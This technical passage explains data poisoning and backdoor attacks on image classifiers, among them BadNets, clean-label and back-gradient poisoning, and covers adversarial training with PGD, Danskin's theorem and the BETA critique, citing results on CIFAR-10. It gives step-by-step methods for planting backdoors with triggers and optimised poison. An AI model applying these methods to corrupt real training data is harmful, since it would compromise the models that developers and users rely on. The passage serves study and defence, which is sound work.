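# Min-max optimisation in data poisoning and backdoor attacks

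## Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The model's owner trains on them without knowing of the change. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output for any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, while handling all other inputs normally. Early backdoor attacks used a fixed pattern and randomly chosen images. Some later attacks choose the poison by optimisation, using a method borrowed from adversarial training, a defence that alternates between finding the inputs on which a model does worst and training the model on them. Adversarial training is a min-max problem, in which one side minimises a function that the other side maximises.

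Attackers can reach much of the data that developers now use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that attackers can manipulate the Internet data used to train large-scale models, and that the growing reliance on pre-trained models increases the exposure. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that training sets often come from unverified sources and are too large to inspect sample by sample.

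### Training a classifier

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, written θ, of which a neural network may have millions. To train it, a developer collects examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

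$$\min_\theta\;\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)}{n}$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for example $i$, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output moves away from the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the model gives a picture of a frog a probability of 0.9 for "frog", the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a far larger loss than a hesitant right answer. The training program calculates how the loss changes with each parameter, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over small batches of examples for many passes through the data.

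The formula treats all examples alike. A false label moves the parameters in the same way as a true one, and poisoning depends on that.

Researchers often test attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network, reached 93.65% accuracy on the test images after training on the clean data.

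### The five steps of a backdoor attack

*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides a backdoor attack by data poisoning into five steps. The standard example is BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first tried on handwritten digits and traffic signs in *BadNets* (2017). Later researchers applied it to CIFAR-10, and the details below follow the version in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023).

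1. The attacker designs a trigger. Here it is a random patch of 3 × 3 pixels, at a randomly chosen place that stays the same in every image.
2. The attacker selects the images to poison: 100 at random from each class except the target class, the label that triggered inputs are to receive. That makes 900 images.
3. The attacker inserts the trigger into the selected images and sets their label to the target class, in this case class 9, the trucks. A frog with the patch now carries the label "truck".
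4. The victim trains a model on the whole set in the ordinary way. Researchers call the result the victim model.
5. The attacker activates the backdoor by giving the trained model a new image that contains the patch.

Zhu and colleagues write the choice in step two as a poisoning mask, a list of zeros and ones in which $m_i = 1$ marks a poisoned image. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the image with the trigger and $y_t$ for the target class, the victim in step four unknowingly minimises

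$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( (1-m_i)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) + m_i\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),y_t)\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the loss on the intended task. The right-hand term is the loss on the 900 altered images, which come from nine classes and have little in common except the patch, so learning to associate the patch with "truck" lowers the loss on all of them. Gu and colleagues looked for traces of such a link inside their own networks. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger. The traffic-sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

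On the digits, they tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the false label, and the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. On the road signs, a sticker-sized yellow square, bomb or flower made the detector classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. With the bomb as trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect the detector.

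An "all-to-one" attack has a single target class. In an "all-to-all" attack, the false label depends on the true one; for example, each digit is labelled as the next digit up. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and kept the originals, whereas Zhu and colleagues replace the originals with triggered copies, which they describe as the usual practice.

Changing the labels can expose the attack, since anyone who looks through the data may notice a frog labelled "truck". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only the inputs and keeping their correct labels, so in an all-to-one attack the attacker poisons images of real trucks. This is harder because the model can recognise a truck without using the patch. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an early study of the problem on CIFAR-10, stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images had no effect with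 fewer than 300 of them. When the attacker also perturbed the images, 75 were enough for the trigger to work on more than half of the test images for five of the ten classes.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most backdoor experiments. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger, which a successful attack leaves unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the victim model assigns to the target class. The poisoning ratio is the share of the training set that the attacker changes, which is 1.8% for the 900 images above. Some papers count differently. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports its 75 images as 1.5% because it counts within one class, but they make up 0.15% of the whole training set.

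*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) excludes the target class, trucks, when calculating the attack success rate. One tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are trucks, and a model with no backdoor will classify most of them correctly with or without the patch. Including them would give such a model a success rate close to 10%.

Zhu and colleagues measured how the success of BadNets on CIFAR-10 depends on the poisoning ratio. The figures below are averages over three runs of an all-to-one attack with randomly chosen images on ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network.

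| Poisoned images per non-target class | Poisoned images in all | Poisoning ratio | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 0.054% | 0.86% |
| 6 | 54 | 0.108% | 1.71% |
| 12 | 108 | 0.216% | 62.57% |
| 24 | 216 | 0.432% | 81.71% |
| 48 | 432 | 0.864% | 89.21% |

With 54 poisoned images the attack fails almost completely, and with 108 it succeeds on most of the test images. A better attack therefore has the most room for improvement at low poisoning ratios, where the measurements are also noisy. In a separate experiment with the same attack at 0.216%, Zhu and colleagues recorded a success rate of 69.73%, seven percentage points above the figure in the table. A gain of a few points at such ratios is therefore weak evidence of a better attack unless the runs are repeated. Clean accuracy in that experiment was 93.97%, which would not alert a victim to the attack. The all-to-all version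 of BadNets is much harder to plant. It succeeded on under 1% of triggered images at 0.216% and on about 76% at 0.864%.

Defenders want a low attack success rate, but they also want the model to label triggered images correctly. A model that no longer classifies the triggered frog as a truck may still classify it as a deer, so Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label.

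### Poisoning without a trigger

Backdoors are one of several aims that a poisoner can have. An availability attack, also called untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Targeted poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model errs on one or a few test inputs chosen in advance, such as a particular photograph. It needs no trigger, and the attacker does not have to alter the chosen inputs. A backdoor works on any input, but someone has to add the trigger to that input, so NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly at test time to make a trained model err, require no access to the training data.

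Khan and Abusaqer compared backdoors with indiscriminate poisoning on handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels, the accuracy of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. When they instead added a white 3 × 3 square to 20% of the images and changed their labels to the target class, accuracy was 89.80%, and the model assigned 98.84% of the triggered test images to that class. The experiment was small, with 8,000 training images and a single random seed, and the difference between the attacks depends on the model. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy under the wrong labels, so an accuracy test does not always reveal even indiscriminate poisoning.

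### What the attacker controls

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could control. In the most limited case, the attacker controls only some of the training data. The victim downloads or buys a dataset, then chooses the network, settings and training procedure independently. Once training begins, the attacker can neither watch it nor correct the poison. The five steps above describe this case.

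An attacker who controls training can do much more than one who only supplies data. Gu and colleagues considered this situation in 2017. A user sends the design of a network to an outside company, gets back trained parameters, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a private set of test images. The company can poison the data, change the learning rate or set the parameters by hand. It can also learn the trigger and the parameters together, as the LIRA attack does, so that they fit each other in a way that a data supplier could not arrange.

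BadNets falls between the two cases. Gu and colleagues assumed control of training but planted the backdoor through the data, so Wu and colleagues list it as a data-poisoning attack. The original experiments used some of that control. For some pairs of digits, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the batch size to make training converge. They also tested whether a backdoor survives further training by someone else, by retraining part of their US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones. To get a larger effect, they amplified the trigger neurons of the US network twentyfold before handing it over, which someone who supplies only data cannot do. This lowered the retrained network's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

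In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phones train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own examples and sends the resulting model updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the participants can corrupt both their data and the updates they send, but cannot control the honest participants or how the server combines the updates. NIST classifies false updates as model poisoning, which it distinguishes from data poisoning. The attacker's influence may fade as honest updates accumulate, whereas a poisoned dataset stays the same throughout training.

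### Surrogate models

BadNets in its basic form requires no knowledge of the victim model, since the patch is arbitrary and the images are chosen at random. Finding the best trigger or the best images does require such knowledge, because the quality of a poison depends on the model later trained on it. This makes the attacker's task a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another. An attacker who only supplies data cannot see the victim model, which does not yet exist at the time of the attack. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model as a stand-in, uses its losses and gradients to optimise the poison, and relies on the poison also working on the victim model.

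Only experiments can show whether a poison made with a surrogate model also works on the victim. The victim may use a different network, start from different random parameters or train for longer, and a poison that fits the surrogate too closely can fail. According to work that NIST summarises, transfer depends on how inherently vulnerable the victim model is and how complex the surrogate is. Some experiments test transfer under harder conditions than others. Zhu and colleagues used an 18-layer network as the surrogate and a 34-layer one as the victim, but the two came from the same family and were trained with the same optimiser, batch size and initial learning rate. A real attacker would have to guess all of these.

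## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training, the defence whose method some poisoning attacks borrow, makes a classifier more resistant to adversarial examples.

### The formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They begin by fixing a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations, the changes δ that an attacker may make to an input. For images, they let every pixel value move up or down by at most ε, which mathematicians call an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius ε. The training problem is then

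$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the program averages over the training set, so the only change from ordinary training is the maximum inside the brackets.

The inner problem is to find the perturbation δ that maximises the loss for fixed θ. Each example has its own δ and keeps its true label. The outer problem is to find the θ that minimises the average of these maximum losses over all examples. Both problems use the same objective function, so any gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the defender, which makes this a zero-sum game.

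### One training step

The inner maximum has no exact formula for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and alters the image instead of the model:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and α is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest edge. The method's name contains "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

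On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 120 can therefore end anywhere between 112 and 128. One step of training runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point within its allowed range.
3. It holds θ fixed and takes seven PGD steps on each image.
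4. It calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed images and takes one step that lowers the loss.
5. It discards the perturbed images and draws the next batch. When an image comes up again, the search starts from a new random point.

Each PGD step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training, so the whole procedure takes roughly eight times as long.

### An example with two weights

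*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) points out that the inner problem can be solved exactly, without a search, when the model is linear, the loss is logistic and each coordinate has its own limit.

A classifier with weights (2, −1) predicts +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. For the input (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, the margin, which is the weighted sum multiplied by the label, is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or about 0.371.

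The attacker can now change each coordinate by up to 0.1. To reduce the margin, the attacker lowers the first coordinate to 0.4 because its weight is positive, and raises the second to 0.3 because its weight is negative. The margin falls to 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5 and the loss rises to about 0.474. No other allowed change raises the loss more. The margin has fallen by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model with large weights is easier to attack.

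The outer step uses the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input (0.4, 0.3), which is about −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3). With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (2.151, −0.887), and the worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.439. A step calculated at the original input would have given the weights (2.155, −0.938) and a worst-case loss of 0.444. Training on the perturbed input lowers the worst-case loss more in this example, mainly because it shrinks the second weight further.

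### Danskin's theorem

In the outer step, the program treats the perturbed images as fixed data. Yet they depend on θ, since a slightly different model would have different worst perturbations. A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s gives conditions under which the program can ignore this dependence. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss over all allowed perturbations of one example, and δ* for the perturbation that produces it. Then

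$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)$$

The gradient of the maximum is the gradient taken at the maximiser, δ*. A small change in θ may also change the best perturbation, but δ* was already the best choice, so to a first approximation the change in perturbation adds nothing to the loss.

The linear example confirms this. Its worst-case margin is $0.5w_1 + 0.2w_2 - 0.1(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. At the weights (2, −1), this expression grows by 0.4 per unit of $w_1$ and 0.3 per unit of $w_2$. These rates are the coordinates of the perturbed input, so differentiating the maximum directly gives the same gradient as training at (0.4, 0.3).

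The formula holds under four conditions. The allowed set must be compact (here, bounded and including its edges), which the pixel ranges satisfy. The loss must be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that is continuous in both θ and δ. Most image networks break this condition because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input and so have a kink at zero. The perturbation δ* must be an exact maximiser over the allowed set, but PGD may stop at a lower local maximum. Finally, δ* must be the only maximiser. If several perturbations tie, φ can have a kink, and the theorem then gives only the slope of φ in each direction, which is the largest of the loss's slopes in that direction at the tied maximisers.

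The kinks in the network are the least serious of these problems. Mądry and colleagues argue that they occupy a set of measure zero, so training will practically never encounter one. Huang and colleagues had already proved a version of the formula that holds at almost every θ for networks with kinks, but their proof also assumes an exact maximiser.

### Origins of the method

Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to Abraham Wald, who developed a theory of statistical decisions in papers from 1939 and 1945. In Wald's theory, the statistician chooses the rule whose largest possible risk is smallest.

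The problem that adversarial training addresses became known in deep networks much later. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found changes that people could barely see. They wondered how a network that handles new images well could fail on near copies of them. They tentatively suggested that such inputs are too improbable to appear in a test set, yet exist close to virtually every test image. They also tried adding these examples to the training data.

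*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks. In a linear model, the effects of many tiny changes add up. Changing the two coordinates above reduced the classifier's margin by 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can be changed. This explanation led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on a weighted sum of the losses on the original images and their FGSM versions.

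In November 2015, two groups derived adversarial training from a min-max problem. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, started from robust optimisation, the study of solutions that remain good when the data vary within a known range. Their algorithm alternates between changing each input by one step to increase the loss and changing the parameters by one step to reduce it, which doubles the training time. Huang and colleagues arrived at the same objective and tested it on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

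Both groups considered the inner problem too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it with a linear model of the network. Mądry and colleagues took several gradient steps instead, and presented evidence that the inner problem is easier than it looks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

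They also criticised the earlier testing. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. The 70% therefore reflected a weak attack, since no classifier can tell identical grey images apart.

### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

In research on adversarial examples, "robust accuracy" means accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images, whereas in *BackdoorBench* it means accuracy on test images that contain the backdoor trigger. Mądry and colleagues measured the first kind in 2017 for a wide residual network trained in three ways, always with ε = 8.

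| Training | Clean test images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM examples than on clean images but misclassified every PGD example, because it had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that a one-step attack produces. PGD training did protect the network, though it lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points. Network size also mattered. A version a tenth as wide reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under the same PGD attack, and very small networks learned only to predict a single class for every input.

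Attacks through a surrogate model were weaker than direct attacks. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network correctly classified 64.2% of seven-step PGD examples made on a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% of those made on the network itself.

One inner step can be enough if it starts from a random point. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made this change to FGSM and needed only six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD attacks. They also described catastrophic overfitting, a failure that may explain why earlier attempts with FGSM had gone wrong.

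Researchers now compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it holds 98 CIFAR-10 models for ε = 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues first and a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues fifth. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the fifth-placed model. The leading model must score at least as high, so the best robust accuracy has risen by about 25 points or more since 2017. This comparison is conservative, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20 steps of PGD used for the 2017 result.

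Later papers have applied the same formula to different threats. For example, *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to poisoned training data.

### Approximate and tied maximisers

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to training that uses it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but adds that the training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. In principle, a wrong solution to the inner problem can stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the wrong solution gives a gradient of zero, although the correct one would have given a direction for improvement.

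Mądry and colleagues argue that even if PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss, that point is the maximum within some smaller region around it. Applied to that region, Danskin's theorem implies that the step on θ lowers the worst-case loss there, which makes the model more resistant to that perturbation. In their experiments, the loss on the perturbed training images also fell steadily.

Even when the loss falls on the perturbations that PGD finds, PGD may miss worse ones. Attacking the trained model with stronger methods gives better evidence. Robey and colleagues tested a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy was 46.74% under ten-step PGD and 44.36% under APGD, a stronger version with an adaptive step size. On this evidence, PGD overstates robustness by a few points, which is a modest error for a method without a guarantee.

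Even when the maximiser is exact, a step against the gradient at that point can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this, contradicting Mądry and colleagues, who had stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that such a step lowers the loss at any maximiser. Cevher's slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* contain a counterexample that is easy to check by hand.

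Let the loss be θδ, where θ is a single parameter and δ can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0, where every δ gives a loss of zero and is therefore a maximiser. Suppose the inner maximisation returns δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, so a descent step lowers θ below zero and the worst-case loss rises. The last step of the corollary's proof is wrong because it infers that the worst-case loss must fall in the direction opposite the gradient from the fact that it rises along the gradient. At a kink, such as the one in |θ| at zero, the loss can rise in both directions.

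Minimising a maximum tends to push θ towards ties with conflicting gradients, even though the result of Huang and colleagues excludes such ties for almost every θ. In the counterexample, the minimum is at the kink. Cevher also reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, a pattern that Mądry and colleagues had taken as reassurance about the inner problem. This pattern makes ties plausible, although the losses are similar rather than equal.

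To correct the error in the corollary, Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi collects several adversarial examples for each input and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent. In the counterexample, equal weights on δ = 1 and δ = −1 give a gradient of zero, so θ correctly stays where it is. On CIFAR-10, DDi made models robust faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for the commonly used networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals between layers. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

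Alternating between attack and training can also fail to converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, model adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns playing their best response to each other. They prove that, even for a linear classifier, this process may never converge, although the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, which is robust. Their result concerns full best responses, whereas PGD training changes θ only slightly between attacks.

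### The training loss and the error rate

A developer ultimately cares about the error rate, the share of inputs the model gets wrong. For a single input, the error jumps between 0 and 1 when the model's decision changes, so it has no useful gradient, and training programs use a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. The loss is an upper bound on the error, so minimising the loss also limits the error. Robey and colleagues object that this reasoning fails for the attacker, who maximises the loss, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

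Their example works with any large number of classes. With ten classes, for instance, the model might respond to perturbation A of an image by giving the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and each of the remaining eight 0.10. For perturbation B of the same image, it might give the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, even though the model still classifies A correctly and only B is an adversarial example.

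Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise a different function, the negative margin, which is the score of a wrong class $j$ minus the score of the true class. If it is positive, the model misclassifies the input. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. If the searches are exact, they find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The defender then minimises cross-entropy at the perturbation BETA selects. Since the two sides no longer optimise the same function, the game is not zero-sum, and the training problem is bilevel rather than min-max.

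BETA training, like PGD training, treats the perturbed input as fixed during the step on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this only when the perturbation maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. BETA uses different functions for the two, so a change in θ may also affect the defender's loss through the perturbation, and the algorithm leaves that effect out.

The criticism is also weaker when adversarial training succeeds. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed perturbation fools the model. If the highest cross-entropy for an image is below about 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the model always classifies the image correctly. The conflict between A and B arises only at higher losses, which are common on CIFAR-10. It does not arise with two classes, because the logistic loss depends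 only on the margin, and the perturbation with the highest loss also has the lowest margin.

Theorists have disputed the extent of the mismatch between the loss and the error. According to Robey and colleagues, two groups claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial error rate of linear models, meaning roughly that minimising the loss need not minimise the error. A third group challenged this claim and extended the analysis beyond linear models.

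In experiments, the new formulation helped most with robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten-step PGD. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.74% at its best point to 39.90% at the end of training, while the BETA-trained network's fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. Keeping the best version of the model avoids most of the decline. When the best versions were tested under the stronger APGD attack, PGD training scored 44.36% and BETA training 44.32% with the same number of inner steps. Doubling BETA's inner steps raised its score to 45.27%, but each step covers nine wrong classes, so the search takes far more computation.

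BETA worked better for testing models than for training them. On nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA from a single start came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which uses 100 steps and five restarts. An older targeted attack, APGD-T, was at least as strong on all nine, also using 30 steps. Targeting individual wrong classes clearly makes an attack more efficient, but the evidence that it trains better models is weaker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the argument, describes the robustness of BETA-trained models only as "competitive".

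## When data poisoning becomes a min-max problem

A poisoner and a victim usually optimise different functions, unlike the two sides in adversarial training. The victim minimises the loss on the whole training set, including the poison, while the attacker cares about how the trained model handles other inputs. Poisoning is therefore a bilevel problem, and it becomes a min-max problem only if the attacker optimises a substitute objective.

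### The bilevel problem

Suppose the attacker adds a set of poisoned points $P$ to the clean training data, and let $r$ be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The victim trains on both, so the finished parameters depend on the poison:

$$\hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_\theta\,\big(L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+r\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta,P)\big)$$

Each $L$ is an average loss. The attacker looks for the poison that scores best on some goal $G$, measured on the finished model:

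$$\max_{P}\; G\big(\hat\theta(P)\big)$$

Training is the inner problem and the choice of poison is the outer one. For an indiscriminate attacker, $G$ is the average loss on clean test inputs, or on similar data if the attacker does not have those. For a backdoor, $G$ could be the negative of the loss on triggered inputs labelled with the target class.

A model with a single parameter $\theta$ shows how the attacker's best choice depends on the victim's training. The model's loss on a data point $x$ is $(x-\theta)^2$, and the clean data have mean 0, so the clean loss is $\theta^2$ plus a constant. The attacker may place poison anywhere between −1 and 1, with $r = 0.25$. If all the poison is at one point $p$, the victim minimises $\theta^2 + 0.25(p-\theta)^2$ and ends at $\theta = 0.2p$. This raises the clean loss by $0.04p^2$, so the attacker's best choices are $p = 1$ and $p = -1$, which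 move $\theta$ to 0.2 and −0.2 respectively and increase the loss by 0.04.

In this model, a formula gives the trained parameter for any poison. A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker would have to retrain a surrogate model to find out what each change to the poison does.

### The gradient through training

An attacker can try to improve a poisoned point $p$ with gradient steps, as PGD does with an image, but $p$ affects the attacker's goal only through the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. By the chain rule, the attacker therefore needs the derivative of $\hat\theta$ with respect to $p$, which describes how the trained parameters would change if the point moved slightly.

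Early attacks obtained this derivative from the optimality conditions of training. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss, here called $T$, is zero. If the poisoned point moves, the parameters must move with it so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dp} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial\theta\,\partial p}$$

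In the one-number model, the second derivative with respect to θ is 2.5 and the mixed derivative is −0.5. The formula gives 0.2, which matches the direct solution.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this approach in 2012 against support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero when an example's margin is at least 1 and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), the 2012 attack was the first demonstration that poisoning works on SVMs, and later researchers extended the approach to other models with convex training losses. Convexity matters because it guarantees that any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

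The method does not scale well to neural networks. The matrix of second derivatives has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a network with 450,000 parameters it has about 200 billion entries. An attacker can avoid writing out the matrix by solving a linear system step by step. But the formula still assumes that training has reached its minimum with high precision, and network training usually stops well before that.

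Back-gradient optimisation removes this requirement. The attacker trains the surrogate for a fixed number of gradient steps. Each step is a smooth function of the parameters and the poison, so applying the chain rule backwards from the last step gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the poison. In the one-number model with a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps from a fixed starting value give a derivative of 0.189, close to the exact value of 0.2.

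A simple version of this calculation would have to store the parameters after every step. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recompute them during the backward pass by running the training steps in reverse, a technique that other researchers had developed for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. Their attack optimises one poisoned point at a time and keeps its label fixed:

1. The attacker copies a training example and gives it a false label.
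2. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean data and the poisoned point for a limited number of steps.
3. The backward pass gives the gradient of the attacker's goal with respect to the poisoned point.
4. The attacker moves the point along this gradient, returns it to the allowed set if necessary, and repeats from step two until the goal stops improving.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on a spam filter with 100 training e-mails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a small neural network with ten hidden neurons. Poison made to attack one linear classifier worked about as well on the other. It had a smaller but noticeable effect on the network, while poison made to attack the network had little effect on the linear classifiers.

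With 1,000 training images of handwritten digits, less than 6% poisoned data almost doubled the error of a logistic regression model. The attack could also be used to cause a particular mistake. With less than 4% poisoned data, the error on the digit 8 rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified 8s as 3s.

The attack on a deep network was much weaker. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones and attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. They calculated the gradient through all its layers, which they believed no earlier poisoning attack had done, but the error rose only slightly. Under the same conditions, the error of a logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned images made to attack the logistic regression had no effect on the network.

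### One function for both sides

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoided differentiating through training by changing the attacker's goal. They studied indiscriminate attacks on a victim who removes outliers and then trains on the remaining data. The attacker therefore chooses poison from the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ of points that pass the filter.

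Their derivation starts from the test loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and arrives at the total training loss:

$$L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)\;\approx\; L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta)+r\,L_{\text{poison}}(\hat\theta,P)$$

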